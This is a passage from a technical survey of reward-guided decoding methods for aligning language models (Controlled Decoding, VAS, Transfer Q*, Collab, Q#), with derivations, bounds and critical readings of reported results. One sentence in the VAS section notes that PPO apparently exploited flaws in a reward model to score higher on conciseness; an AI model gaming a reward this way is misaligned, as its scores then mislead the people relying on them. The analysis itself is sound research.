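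Han and colleagues also report a problem that might affect CD-Q. In a side experiment, they trained a network to produce Q-values for all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary at once. Targets that averaged over the entire vocabulary, as CD-Q's do, worked much worse than targets based on the one token that π0 had sampled. The researchers suspect that rare tokens get so little training that their estimates are almost arbitrary, and that averaging exactly over the vocabulary includes these estimates in the targets. Ignoring rare tokens during decoding helped, as did a different network design, but no version matched a network that scores one text at a time.

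### Choosing tokens or blocks

Tokenwise sampling applies the steering rule at every token. The CD network returns values for the whole vocabulary in one call, but VAS must run its network separately on each candidate text, so it scores only the k most likely tokens, usually with k = 20.

The unscored tokens still need a factor. Leaving their probabilities unchanged amounts to giving them a value of zero, which is arbitrary because reward scales have no natural zero point. Suppose the top k tokens hold 95% of the probability and all have values near −2. At η = 0.5, the rule multiplies their weight by exp(−4) ≈ 0.018. The unscored tokens would rise from 5% of the probability to about 74%, and the model would mostly write unlikely words. VAS avoids this by giving every unscored token the mean value of the top k, so as a group they keep roughly their original share of the probability. When Han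 and colleagues removed this correction, performance dropped considerably.

A larger k brings the decoder closer to the exact rule, but in a test on concise summaries, k = 10 and k = 20 did better than k = 100 or k = 200. Han and colleagues suggest that a small k keeps the output closer to the frozen model. They tested only one steering strength, so a larger k might do better with weaker steering.

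Mudgal and colleagues also introduced blockwise selection, which works like best-of-N on short stretches of text. The decoder samples K continuations of M tokens each from π0, keeps the one whose resulting prefix has the highest value, and repeats until the answer is complete. This procedure has no η, but a larger K or a smaller M steers more strongly. If M covers the whole answer, the method becomes best-of-K with the value network scoring the answers.

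The best-of-N bound on KL divergence applies to each block's selection, so the bound for a whole answer is the per-block bound times the number of blocks. With K = 6 and three blocks, it is 2.88, about the same as the 2.93 for best-of-50, but the blockwise decoder generates only as much text as best-of-6. It discards weak continuations early and uses its remaining samples to extend a good opening. A user can start reading after the first block, whereas best-of-N must finish every answer before it shows one. Blockwise selection needs no token probabilities, so it could work through an API that returns only text, as long as the API can continue a partial answer.

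### Controlled Decoding on PaLM 2

Mudgal and colleagues ran most of their experiments on PaLM 2-XXS, the smallest model in a family Google released in 2023. They compared CD with best-of-K, PPO, DPO and identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO with extra regularization. For DPO and IPO, they sampled new answers from the model and ranked them by reward instead of using a fixed dataset.

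The cleanest test in Controlled Decoding used the length of a reply as the reward. Length can be measured exactly, so no method could gain by exploiting a reward model's mistakes. Blockwise CD-Q with K = 6 reached about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. Both tokenwise versions of CD did better than PPO, DPO and IPO. Blockwise CD-FUDGE did much worse than blockwise CD-Q, and the researchers suspect this is because its predictions are noisier. This is plausible because choosing the highest of several noisy estimates tends to pick an overestimate.

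For helpfulness and harmlessness, a larger PaLM 2 model judged the replies. Tokenwise control gave little improvement over the baselines. Both blockwise versions improved the win rate substantially, but neither matched best-of-K. In summarization, blockwise CD-Q beat IPO but again did worse than best-of-K.

One reason may be inaccurate value estimates. The researchers used the value networks to pick the preferred answer in 1,500 test pairs of complete answers from Anthropic's dialogue dataset. The reward model chose correctly 70.9% of the time, CD-Q 63.1% and CD-FUDGE 62.9%. This should have been the easiest case for the value networks, because the correct value of a complete answer is the reward model's score. Mudgal and colleagues blame noisy training data. Another possible cause is that the networks learned from replies to Reddit conversations, which may differ from the test dialogues.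 The networks' rankings of single tokens are probably even less reliable than their rankings of complete answers.

The results for block size fit this explanation. At a given KL divergence, win rates improved as blocks got longer, up to 32 tokens. The researchers did not try longer blocks because the savings over best-of-K would disappear. Two candidate tokens often lead to nearly the same answers, but two blocks of 32 tokens can differ a lot in content, so a rough estimate may be enough to tell them apart.

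In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) held K fixed instead of the KL divergence, so longer blocks meant fewer selections and weaker steering. Win rates in their dialogue tests with Gemma-2-2B fell as blocks grew from 16 to 256 tokens, which only seems to contradict the earlier finding. On another dataset, they also tried blocks of 4 and 8 tokens, and rewards improved most with blocks of 16 or 32. They too suggest that a value network has trouble distinguishing very short blocks.

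In several experiments, Mudgal and colleagues tested whether a value network still works when the language model changes. A network trained for PaLM 2-XXS steered two larger PaLM 2 models about as well as best-of-K, even though V(s) depends on how a particular model finishes the text and so in principle shouldn't transfer. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports similar transfer among Llama 3 models. A value network trained on answers from a 3-billion-parameter model raised average reward by 11.8 points on that model, 11.5 on a 1-billion-parameter model and 12.8 on an 8-billion-parameter model. The decoder needs only a ranking of the candidate blocks to choose one, and that ranking may be the same for related models even if they finish the text differently.

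The same CD-Q network also worked on a model already fine-tuned with DPO. At a KL divergence of about 5, the combination needed K = 8 to match the win rate of blockwise CD-Q alone with K = 32. However, choosing the best of four complete answers from the DPO model did as well on helpfulness and harmlessness as the combination with K = 4. Blockwise selection was clearly better than this baseline only when the reward was length.

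### VAS on summaries and dialogue

Han and colleagues tested VAS on LLaMA 7B models that had already been fine-tuned on ordinary examples of each task. For summarization, they used SEAHORSE, a dataset of summaries that people rated on several qualities. They built a separate reward for each of three qualities: whether the source supports everything in the summary (attribution), whether the summary covers the main ideas, and whether it is concise. GPT-4 then compared summaries from VAS with those from other methods. The table gives the share of comparisons that VAS won.

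| Quality | Against best-of-128 | Against FUDGE | Against PPO | Against the frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 49.7% | 59.2% | 64.8% | 73.1% |
| Main ideas | 48.3% | 61.1% | 59.3% | 77.0% |
| Conciseness | 49.2% | 58.8% | 56.2% | 74.9% |
| Average | 49.1% | 59.7% | 60.1% | 75.0% |

VAS nearly matched best-of-128, and with k = 20 it decoded about 4.4 times faster. PPO reached a higher reward for conciseness, yet GPT-4 preferred the VAS summaries, which suggests that PPO had exploited flaws in the reward model. The comparison with FUDGE is weaker evidence about training methods, because FUDGE's classifier learned from human labels and was not trained to maximize the reward. The unusual judging prompt asked GPT-4 to predict the choice of a fictional reader who loves literature and cares about grammar, so style may have affected its judgments more than the three qualities did.

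On Anthropic's dialogue dataset, VAS won 55% of comparisons with DPO and did about as well as best-of-128. DPO did not use the reward model, so the two methods were trained on different signals. PPO did poorly even after the researchers tried three implementations and more than 20 settings, which makes it a weak baseline here.

The same models were also tested on tasks unrelated to their training. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions graded out of ten, the frozen model scored 3.38, DPO 3.91 and VAS 4.29. On medical multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell from 33.8% to 31.1% under VAS and to 25.9% after DPO, so steering weakened some of the model's other abilities, but less than fine-tuning did.

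These dialogue results are hard to reconcile with those for CD. Both teams applied the steering rule token by token with the same kind of value, but Mudgal and colleagues saw little improvement while Han and colleagues nearly matched best-of-128. The studies used different language models, reward models and judges, so their results aren't directly comparable. The side experiment with 32,000 outputs suggests one possible cause, which is that VAS takes each candidate text as input and scores only likely tokens, whereas CD estimates values for the entire vocabulary in a single call.

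More accurate values lead to better text. Han and colleagues measured accuracy by generating ten endings for each half-finished answer and comparing their average reward with the value network's prediction. As the training set grew from 32,000 to 96,000 examples, the mean squared error fell from 0.852 to 0.676 and the reward of the steered text rose from 0.287 to 0.411. Both were still improving at the largest size. The value network can also be smaller than the language model. Steering the 7-billion-parameter model with a 1-billion-parameter network beat using the model alone in 68% of dialogue comparisons, though a larger network did better.

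### Steering GPT-3.5 through its API

OpenAI's API returned the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each step. Han and colleagues used these probabilities to teach GPT-3.5 to turn a user's request into software commands that search for homes. They collected GPT-3.5's responses to 8,000 requests, marked each as a success or a failure, and trained a value network with 1 billion parameters on them. At each step, the decoder chose the token with the highest combined score from GPT-3.5 and the value network.

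With only a description of the commands in the prompt, GPT-3.5 succeeded 17.4% of the time, and VAS raised this to 27.9%. With a worked example in the prompt, GPT-3.5 succeeded 62.8% of the time without VAS and 84.5% with it. VAS may have helped more when the prompt included an example because it can choose only among the model's five most likely tokens, so it can't select the correct command when that command is not among them.

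The success signal in this task was also unusually reliable because a program can check whether a search is correct. A reward model for open-ended conversation would have introduced its own errors.

### Adjusting and combining rewards

A user can change the steering strength without retraining anything. Han and colleagues showed this with two value networks, one trained for short answers and the other for formal ones. As they increased the strength of the first, the average word count fell steadily. Increasing the strength of the second moved explanations from jokes and slang to textbook prose. At the casual end, some answers lost their content. For example, when asked to explain peripheral vascular disease, the model replied with a single question about blood not reaching the arms or legs.

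Combining rewards is equally simple for this kind of value. An average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so if r = w1·r1 + w2·r2, then

V(s) = w1·V1(s) + w2·V2(s).

The developer can train a separate network for each reward and choose the weights at decoding time. The equation holds because the same policy, π0, finishes the answer for every reward. It fails for values that assume the best continuation, since that continuation changes with the reward. FUDGE combines attributes by adding log-probabilities, which is exact only if the attributes are independent given the text so far.

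Mudgal and colleagues combined the reward for helpfulness and harmlessness with a penalty for length, because steering toward that reward alone had made replies longer. The penalty brought replies back to their original length but lowered the win rate. Han and colleagues combined their three summarization rewards with equal weights and improved all of them at once. PPO trained on the sum of the same rewards alternated between them and eventually improved one at the expense of the others.

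Equal weights don't guarantee that rewards have equal influence. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) proves that a reward's effect on the ranking of candidates is proportional to its weight times the spread of its scores. If helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 2 among the candidates and safety scores have one of 0.5, equal weights make helpfulness count four times as much as safety. The paper's remedy is to subtract each reward's mean over the current candidates and divide by its standard deviation. The weights then set each reward's relative influence, although the set of achievable trade-offs stays the same. But when all candidates are almost equally safe, dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns trivial differences in safety into large ones.

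Son and colleagues train a CD-FUDGE network for each reward and recompute the weights before selecting each block instead of fixing them in advance. They choose the weights that make the best achievable combined value as low as possible. This puts most of the weight on whichever reward is doing worst, so an answer cannot make up for poor safety with extra helpfulness. With two rewards and K = 16, computing the weights made decoding less than 4.5% slower than ordinary blockwise CD.

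They judged each answer by the lower of its helpfulness and harmlessness scores. On this measure, GPT-4o preferred their method to the frozen model 59.1% of the time, against 57.6% for blockwise CD with equal weights. With about a thousand test prompts, a difference of 1.5 points could easily be chance, although the gains were larger when reward models did the scoring. The method also depends on the two rewards having comparable scales, since adding a constant to every harmlessness score can change which reward is lower.

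### Errors in the value estimates

The steering rule puts the value in an exponent, so small errors in the estimate can have large effects. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each estimate is off by at most ε, the errors can move up to tanh(ε/(2η)) of the probability to the wrong tokens. For a safety reward between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 at η = 0.1 can misplace as much as 46% of the probability. The rule also changes the probabilities of tokens that would all have led to safe answers, which may make the text less helpful or less fluent without making it safer.

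Their alternative uses the same value, here the probability that the frozen model will finish the answer safely. The decoder removes every token whose value is below a threshold c and samples from the rest in their original proportions. An error in the estimated value then matters only if it moves a token across the threshold, so this is an improvement only when most values are far from c.

With exact values, the filter also has a guarantee. Suppose that the frozen model answers a certain prompt safely with probability p. The share of its safe answers that the filter would interrupt is at most

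c/(1−c) · (1−p)/p.

For p = 0.9, this is 11% at c = 0.5 and about 3% at c = 0.2. The proof assumes that, while π0 is writing, the expected value after the next token equals the current value. An answer that ends safely therefore seldom has a very low value along the way. A trained network does not satisfy this condition exactly, so the researchers set the threshold on a separate sample of safe answers, which restores control over the error rate. A filter suits safety better than helpfulness, because it treats all tokens above the threshold alike, whether they lead to a mediocre answer or an excellent one.

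Liu and colleagues trace much of the error to the training data. CD-FUDGE and VAS learn from answers written by the frozen model, but a strongly steered model writes text that the frozen model rarely produces. The value network is therefore least reliable on the text it steers the model toward. Their method samples four answers to each prompt and trains a value network as in CD-FUDGE. It then uses that network to steer the model as it generates new answers, and trains again on those answers.

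In dialogue tests with Llama-3-8B, the second round of training raised average reward from about 2.8 to 3.1, and a third added only 0.05. In summarization, the second round made almost no difference. Each additional round adds computation to training. After the first round, a steered model writes the endings, so the network learns the reward to expect when this better model, instead of π0, completes the answer.

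## Transfer Q*: estimating value from the answers of an already aligned model

In Transfer Q*, Chakraborty and colleagues estimate the value of each candidate token by having a published aligned model, typically one tuned with DPO, finish the answer after that token. A reward model then scores the finished answer. The method needs no value network, so it avoids the extra rounds of sampling and training that Liu and colleagues needed to retrain theirs on a steered model's answers.

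Transfer Q* argues that Controlled Decoding underestimates what a better model could do with the same opening, because Controlled Decoding assumes that the frozen model will finish the answer. If the frozen model usually gets the end of a proof wrong, the words "Let x be" receive a low value, even though a better model could write a correct proof from there. The decoder may then avoid proofs and favor mediocre answers that the frozen model can complete.

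The ideal quantity, on this view, is the Q-value under the unrestricted best policy:

Q*(s,a) = max_π Q^π(s,a),

where Q^π assumes that policy π writes the rest. Transfer Q* replaces Q* with the aligned model's expected reward. If fine-tuning found the exact optimum of reward minus KL penalty, this substitute is never below the frozen model's value and never above Q*. Its ranking of the tokens could still be worse than the frozen model's, because fine-tuning may raise the value of one token much more than that of another.

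### Direct transfer

Direct transfer applies when the aligned model was tuned for the same reward that the decoder uses. Call the aligned model's token probabilities π1. To choose each token, the decoder does the following:

1. It samples k candidate tokens from π1.
2. It appends each candidate to the text and lets the aligned model write one continuation.
3. It scores each completed answer with the reward model and uses the score as the candidate's Q-value.
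4. It gives each candidate a probability proportional to π1(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/α), then draws one and appends it.

This is the steering rule with α in place of η, but the starting probabilities come from the aligned model. The frozen model π0 is not used. Direct transfer is therefore equivalent to Controlled Decoding with the aligned model as the frozen model and rollouts instead of a value network. The aligned model's continuations also fall short of the best possible ones, so direct transfer still understates values, though less severely.

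A single rollout per candidate token gives a noisy estimate of its value. Suppose that answers continuing from token A score 2.0 on average, answers continuing from token B score 1.5, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With one rollout each, B scores higher than A about 36% of the time. Ten rollouts each would reduce this to 13% but require ten times as much computation.

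Even with single rollouts, the method is slow. On one GPU with 7-billion-parameter models, *GenARM* (2024) measured 131 seconds for a 128-token answer, compared with 7.7 seconds for ARGS, even though the tested implementation extended each candidate by only 20 tokens instead of finishing the answer. Because of this limit, the reward model still scored partial text, a weakness of ARGS that rollouts are meant to remove.

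### Indirect transfer

The available model was often tuned for a different reward, r1. Indirect transfer corrects for the difference by weighting some rollouts more than others.

Let ρ0(y), ρ1(y) and ρr(y) be the probabilities of a whole answer y under the frozen model, the available aligned model and an ideal model tuned for the target reward r. If both aligned models are exact solutions of the fine-tuning problem with KL weight β, then

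ρ1(y) = ρ0(y) · exp(r1(y)/β) / Z1,

ρr(y) = ρ0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Zr,

where Z1 and Zr make the probabilities add up to one. Dividing ρr by ρ1 cancels the frozen model and leaves the importance weight

w(y) = ρr(y)/ρ1(y) = exp( (r(y) − r1(y))/β ) · Z1/Zr.

An answer counts for more if the target reward rates it higher than the old reward did. The correction works because

Σ_y ρ1(y) · w(y) · r(y) = Σ_y ρr(y) · r(y).

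The average weighted reward of the available model's answers thus equals the average reward of the ideal model's answers, even though no one has trained the ideal model. The decoder does not need r1 as an input either. Rearranging the formula for ρ1 gives r1(y) = β · ln(ρ1(y)/ρ0(y)) plus a constant, so the old reward can be computed from the two models' probabilities, up to that constant.

The constants are harder to handle. Chakraborty and colleagues derive the weight for a whole answer, but their algorithm uses the corresponding ratio for the continuation alone. The two differ by a factor that depends on the candidate token, so omitting it affects how candidates compare. The derivation also starts from the ideal model's token probabilities, which are unavailable, so the algorithm starts from π1 here too.

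A larger problem is that importance weights can vary widely. Suppose that after some token the available model writes answer X 90% of the time and answer Y 10% of the time, with β = 0.1. Both rewards give X the same score, but the target reward scores Y 0.3 higher than the old one does. Y's exponential factor is then exp(0.3/0.1) = exp(3) ≈ 20, and after normalization X has weight 0.34 and Y has weight 6.9.

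If the target reward is 0.5 for X and 1 for Y, the correct value of the token is 0.85. A single rollout gives an estimate of 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.17 nine times out of ten and 6.9 otherwise. These estimates average 0.85, but neither is close to it. With α = 1, the steering rule multiplies the token's probability by about 1.2 if the rollout is X and by about 1,000 if it is Y.

The problem grows quickly as the rewards diverge. If (r − r1)/β is normally distributed over the available model's answers with standard deviation σ, the variance of the weights is exp(σ²) − 1, and roughly exp(σ²) rollouts are worth one from the ideal model. That is about 55 rollouts at σ = 2 and about 8,100 at σ = 3. With β = 0.1, σ is 2 when the difference between the two rewards has a standard deviation of only 0.2.

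Using one rollout also makes the estimates depend on the reward scale's arbitrary zero point. Adding ten points to every score raises each candidate's estimate by 10w, where w is its weight, so candidates with large weights gain far more than the rest.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 of Chakraborty and colleagues covers direct transfer and has two parts. One part bounds the difference between V*, the highest expected reward that any policy can earn on a prompt, and V, the expected reward under Transfer Q*:

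V* − V ≤ β · KL(ρ*‖ρ0) − α · h.

Here ρ* is the unrestricted best policy. The term h is the expected KL divergence between the decoder's token choices and the aligned model's, added up along the answer. The other part limits drift from the frozen model. For rewards between 0 and r_max and answers of T tokens,

KL(decoder‖ρ0) ≤ (1/β + T/α) · r_max.

The proof of the reward bound compares the aligned model first with ρ* and then with the decoder. The aligned model maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence from ρ0, so it scores at least as well as ρ* on this objective. Rearranging shows that its reward is at most β · KL(ρ*‖ρ0) below the best possible. At each token, the decoder could keep the aligned model's probabilities without penalty, so it changes them only if the gain in expected reward is at least α times the resulting divergence. These gains add up to at least α · h. The proof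 assumes perfect fine-tuning and exact expected rewards, not estimates from single rollouts.

How much the reward bound says depends on the KL term. With no restriction on drift, the best policy always writes the highest-scoring answer, y*. It gives that answer a probability of 1, so

KL(ρ*‖ρ0) = 1 · ln(1/ρ0(y*)) = −ln ρ0(y*).

Long answers have tiny probabilities, even if each token is quite likely. The table gives β · KL(ρ*‖ρ0) for four examples. If the reward is between 0 and 1, the gap cannot exceed 1, so any larger value is uninformative.

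| Best answer under the frozen model | −ln ρ0(y*) | Bound at β = 0.1 | Bound at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token with probability 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| 10 tokens with probability 0.5 each | 6.9 | 0.69 | 0.069 |
| 100 tokens with probability 0.5 each | 69 | 6.9 | 0.69 |
| 500 tokens with probability 0.5 each | 347 | 35 | 3.5 |

Subtracting α · h does not make the bound useful for the longer examples. The decoder gains at least α · h over the aligned model, and no gain can exceed 1, so α · h is at most 1. Subtracting it could lower the 6.9 in the third row only to 5.9.

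A smaller β tightens the reward bound but loosens the limit on drift. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 for the 100-token answer without relying on h, β must be about 0.0014. With α = 1 and a maximum reward of 1, the theorem then allows a KL divergence of nearly 800, compared with a limit of 3.86 for best-of-128.

The bound is more useful when many answers share the top score, because the KL term then depends on their total probability. If a program checks each answer and the frozen model passes 10% of the time, the term is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3. At β = 0.1, the bound then guarantees an expected pass rate of at least 77%. The bound is still loose, since a perfectly tuned model would pass more than 99.9% of the time.

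The term β · KL(ρ*‖ρ0) also applies to the aligned model without steering. The only guaranteed benefit of the token-by-token search is α · h. The theorem doesn't compare Transfer Q* with Controlled Decoding.

### Six setups with small models

Chakraborty and colleagues tested direct transfer in six setups, all with language models of about 7 billion parameters. Four setups each paired a different frozen model (Mistral, Pythia, OpenChat or Llama 2) with an aligned counterpart. The other two repeated the Mistral setup with reward models built on Google's Gemma. The prompts came from the preference datasets UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and Berkeley Nectar. The decoder considered k = 10 candidates with α = 1.

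Transfer Q* had the highest average reward in all six setups. In three of them, GPT-4 also rated answers to 300 randomly chosen prompts for relevance, accuracy and insight. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that Transfer Q* won or tied.

| Opponent | Mistral, UltraFeedback | Pythia, HH-RLHF | OpenChat, Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS on the frozen model | 86.7% | 72.0% | 75.3% |
| The DPO model alone | 70.7% | 77.3% | 70.0% |
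| ARGS on the DPO model | 68.0% | 71.3% | 74.0% |
| Controlled Decoding, approximate version | 66.7% | 65.3% | 67.3% |

The approximate version of Controlled Decoding won about a third of its comparisons with Transfer Q* outright, so Transfer Q* won more often than it lost if fewer than about 30% were ties. That seems likely, since only about 5% of the comparisons between Transfer Q* and DPO in *GenARM* were ties.

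The paper also reports that Transfer Q* achieved up to 1.45 times the average reward of Controlled Decoding. Its charts rescale rewards so that the frozen model scores 0 and Transfer Q* scores 1. If the ratio comes from these rescaled scores, Transfer Q*'s improvement over the frozen model was at most 45% larger than Controlled Decoding's. If it comes from raw scores, the ratio depends on the reward scale's arbitrary zero point. In either case, the difference in reward points can't be worked out from the ratio alone.

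Transfer Q* produced the least repetitive text on the Nectar prompts, and the closest in meaning to the prompt. The printed samples are less impressive. When the prompt was to continue the sequence 2, 6, 14, 30, 62, the steered model generated an incorrect rule, that each number is three times the one before. The correct rule is to double and add 2, which gives 126. The model also generated a paragraph about school laptops when the prompt required just a 1 for a breach of protocol or a 0 otherwise.

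### The missing value network and the head start

Chakraborty and colleagues did not have Mudgal and colleagues' code for Controlled Decoding, so they compared Transfer Q* with an approximation that lacked the trained value network. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about Controlled Decoding as published, which would need to be tested with that network.

Transfer Q* also takes both its candidates and their starting probabilities from an already aligned model, which must account for some of its advantage over steering the frozen model. Comparing it with ARGS on the DPO model is fairer because both methods then start from an aligned model, and Transfer Q* still won or tied 68–74% of the time. Best-of-N on the same DPO model would be a more demanding baseline, particularly since Mudgal and colleagues found it hard to beat with Controlled Decoding. Chakraborty and colleagues treat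 best-of-N as an ideal reference in their opening comparison and report that Transfer Q* narrows the gap to it, which suggests that best-of-N still earned more reward.

Direct transfer also doesn't remove the expense of fine-tuning, because someone must first tune the aligned model. A developer who has a model tuned for the right reward could use it directly, so steering is worthwhile only if the additional quality justifies a much slower answer.

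Later tests on LLaMA-7B cast doubt on how much Transfer Q* improves answers. *GenARM* ran it on 300 prompts from HH-RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge. Transfer Q* won 31.0% of comparisons with DPO, tied 5.4% and lost 63.6%, whereas the original paper reports wins or ties in at least 70%. It took 17 times as long as ARGS but did only slightly better, since ARGS won 24.4% of its comparisons with DPO. Against GenARM's own method, Transfer Q* and ARGS lost about equally often (about 66% and 65% of the time). The 20-token shortcut and differences in the models may each explain part of the poor result.

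*LLMdoctor* (2026) reports almost the same figures with GPT-4o as the judge: 31.3% wins, 4.1% ties and 64.6% losses against DPO. It used the same starting model, dataset and number of prompts, so it provides little independent confirmation. It also finds that Transfer Q* produced less diverse text than ARGS, contrary to the original claim.

### When the target reward changes

Chakraborty and colleagues tested indirect transfer on artificial rewards, which they created by altering the final layer of a reward model, for instance by making its weights sparse. No one had tuned a language model for these rewards, so a correction was necessary. Across four cases, two on UltraFeedback and two on Nectar, indirect transfer had the highest average reward. Direct transfer, which omits this correction, did noticeably worse.

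Two further tests used real reward models. In the first, the aligned model had been matched to a Mistral reward model, and the target was a Gemma-7B one. In the second, the aligned model was a version of Pythia, and the target was a Llama reward model. Indirect transfer again earned the most reward in both, even though the original and target reward scores had very different distributions in the Pythia test.

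The distribution of scores can change without a change in preferences, for example if a constant is added to every score. Importance weights matter only where rankings or the gaps between scores differ, and plots of score distributions don't show how often that happens.

The distinction between direct and indirect transfer is also unclear in these experiments. One of the six direct setups steers the aligned Mistral model with a Gemma-7B reward model on UltraFeedback, but in a test of indirect transfer on the same dataset, switching from a Mistral reward to a Gemma-7B reward counts as a change of reward. DPO uses no separate reward model, so which reward a DPO model was "tuned for" is partly a matter of interpretation.

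The reward-shift tests measure only average reward, scored by the same model that steered the text. This was the only option for the artificial rewards, because a reward model with a damaged final layer doesn't represent any human judgment that GPT-4 could assess. For the real rewards, an independent judge could have shown whether higher scores meant better answers.

### Collab: choosing among several aligned models

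Importance weights help when the only available model is poorly matched. *Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) instead uses several aligned models and chooses among them at every token. For example, a chat model might write most of an explanation while a chemistry model supplies the technical phrases.

For each token, every model in the pool samples 10 candidates. The decoder estimates each candidate's Q-value by letting the model that proposed it finish the answer and scoring the result with the target reward. A candidate a from model j then has the score

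Q_j(s,a) − α · KL(π_j‖π_ref),

where π_ref is a reference model. The decoder appends the candidate with the highest score, and all the models continue from the new text. The KL term is the same for every token that a model proposes, so it acts as a handicap on the whole model. If model 1's best token has a Q-value of 0.7 and a divergence of 0.1, and model 2's has 0.8 and 0.3, model 1 supplies the token at α = 1, by 0.6 to 0.5.

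This procedure does at least as well as the best single model if the values are exact, every token is a candidate and there is no handicap. At any prefix, some token has a value at least as high as the best model's average, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. The decoder picks such a token, so the best model's expected reward never falls as the answer grows, and the final reward is at least what that model would be expected to get alone. The guarantee no longer holds when values come from single rollouts or the list of candidates is short.

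Collab can still miss good combinations of models, because each Q-value assumes that one model writes the rest of the answer. Suppose token A leads to a reward of 0.5 if either model finishes alone and 0.9 if they take turns, while token B leads to 0.6 in every case. Collab picks B because it compares only the 0.5 and the 0.6. Accounting for later switches between models would require working backward from every possible ending, which is infeasible. Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues call their rule a "crude proxy" for that calculation.

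Their theorem bounds the loss relative to the best policy for the target reward by

min_j [ δ_j + α · KL(π_j‖π_ref) ] + β · KL(ρ*‖ρ_ref).

δ_j is the largest difference, over all possible continuations, between the target reward and the reward used to tune model j. A larger and more varied pool makes it more likely that some δ_j is small. But the rewards used to tune the models are usually unknown, so the bound usually cannot be calculated. The bound also keeps the KL term that made the Transfer Q* bound uninformative for long answers.

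### Results with two models

The experiments used seven setups, each with two aligned models of about 7 billion parameters. Four used prompts from Nectar and three used HH-RLHF. One baseline steered each model on its own with Transfer Q*. The other was a form of best-of-N that sampled answers from the individual models and kept the one with the highest target reward. GPT-4 again judged answers to 300 prompts.

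| Opponent | Lowest win-or-tie rate for Collab | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 with Transfer Q* | 57.1% | 71.9% |
| Model 2 with Transfer Q* | 55.1% | 71.9% |
| Best-of-N over both models | 50.0% | 73.8% |

The lower figures are weak. In the setup with the 50.0% figure, best-of-N won half the comparisons outright, so Collab won at most half. The paper doesn't specify N, but Collab generates up to 20 rollouts for every token, so best-of-N would have taken less compute even with a fairly large N.

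Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues also report up to 1.56 times the average reward of earlier decoding methods. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 1.45 because they rescale rewards differently from the Transfer Q* paper. They set the lowest observed reward on each dataset to zero, so one very bad answer could change the ratio.

Varied models helped more than similar ones. In a separate test, switching between two similar models gave poor results, while switching between two different ones raised average reward above that of either model alone. Adding more varied models raised it further. One of the seven main setups doesn't fit this pattern well. Although it paired two versions of the same model, Zephyr-7B-α and Zephyr-7B-β, Collab won or tied 71.9% of comparisons with the first and 63.6% with the second.

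Some printed samples show a clear benefit from Collab. In one, the question is how many eggs nine chickens lay in nine days if 1.5 chickens lay 1.5 eggs in 1.5 days. One of the models answered 81, while Collab's answer used the rate of two-thirds of an egg per chicken per day to get the correct total of 54.

Collab multiplies the computation of Transfer Q* by the number of models, because each model must finish its own candidates. *FutureBridge* (2026) moves the generation of continuations into training. At selected points in a problem, a large model proposes next tokens for a small one, Qwen3-1.7B, and a trained ranker picks one of them. The ranker learned from continuations with verified answers, so the decoder doesn't need to generate trial text. Preparing the data and training took 51 GPU-hours, including 29 to generate the verified continuations. Decoding is still slower than letting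 the small model write alone, because the ranker scores about 13 candidates at each selected point.

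## Q#: learning the value that is optimal under a KL penalty

Controlled Decoding, VAS and Transfer Q* all estimate a token's value from expected reward alone. But a steered decoder also diverges from the frozen model, and under a KL penalty, future divergence should lower a token's value. In Q#, Zhou and colleagues use the soft optimal Q-value, which includes this future penalty, and estimate it entirely from answers that the frozen model completes.

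### The soft Bellman equations

The goal is to find the policy π that maximizes, over whole answers,

E_π[r] − η · KL(π‖π0).

Let V_η(s) be the maximum, over all policies, of expected reward minus η times the remaining KL divergence, starting from prefix s. Let Q_η(s,a) be the same quantity after token a is appended to s.

Both can be found by working backward from the end. A finished answer has no further divergence, so its value is its score r. Appending a token has only one possible outcome, so Q_η(s,a) = V_η(s⊕a). At an unfinished prefix, the policy must choose the next-token distribution that maximizes

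Σ_a π(a|s) · Q_η(s,a) − η · KL(π‖π0).

This is the one-token problem behind the steering rule, with Q_η in place of Q. Its solution is therefore π0(a|s)·exp(Q_η(s,a)/η), divided by the total Z(s), and the maximum it reaches is η·ln Z(s). Written out,

V_η(s) = η · ln Σ_a π0(a|s) · exp( Q_η(s,a)/η ).

These relations are the soft Bellman equations. Controlled Decoding's Bellman equation has a plain average over next tokens in the same place.

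For text, the recursion can be removed. Dividing the last equation by η and taking exponentials gives

exp( V_η(s)/η ) = Σ_a π0(a|s) · exp( V_η(s⊕a)/η ).

The quantity exp(V_η/η) at a prefix is thus an ordinary average, under the frozen model, of the same quantity one token later. That quantity is in turn an average over the token after it, and so on until the answer ends and the quantity equals exp(r/η). Therefore

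Q_η(s,a) = η · ln E[ exp(r/η) | the text so far is s, a comes next, and π0 continues ].

The best policy does not appear on the right-hand side, so we can calculate its value without having the policy or even an approximation of it. The step depends on deterministic transitions. If a token could lead to several states, Q_η would be an average of V_η over those states, and the exponential of an average is not the average of the exponentials. Zhou and colleagues credit the formula to earlier work and contribute a way to learn it for language models, with a guarantee.

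The rule solves the whole-answer problem, as multiplying the steered probabilities along an answer confirms. Each token contributes the factor π0(a|s)·exp(V_η(s⊕a)/η)/exp(V_η(s)/η), and the exponentials cancel between neighboring tokens. This leaves the frozen model's probability of the whole answer times exp(r/η), divided by a constant for the prompt. PPO and DPO are meant to reach this same policy by fine-tuning. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, notes that ordinary values give the same product only if the accumulated normalizing constants are equal for every answer.

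### Why the mean reward is not enough

The formula averages the exponentials of the frozen model's rewards, so the spread of the rewards matters as well as their mean. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 0.5, while another leads to 1 or 0 with equal probability. Controlled Decoding gives both a value of 0.5. At η = 0.1, their soft values are 0.5 and 0.93. The second is higher because a steered decoder can go on to select the good endings after that token.

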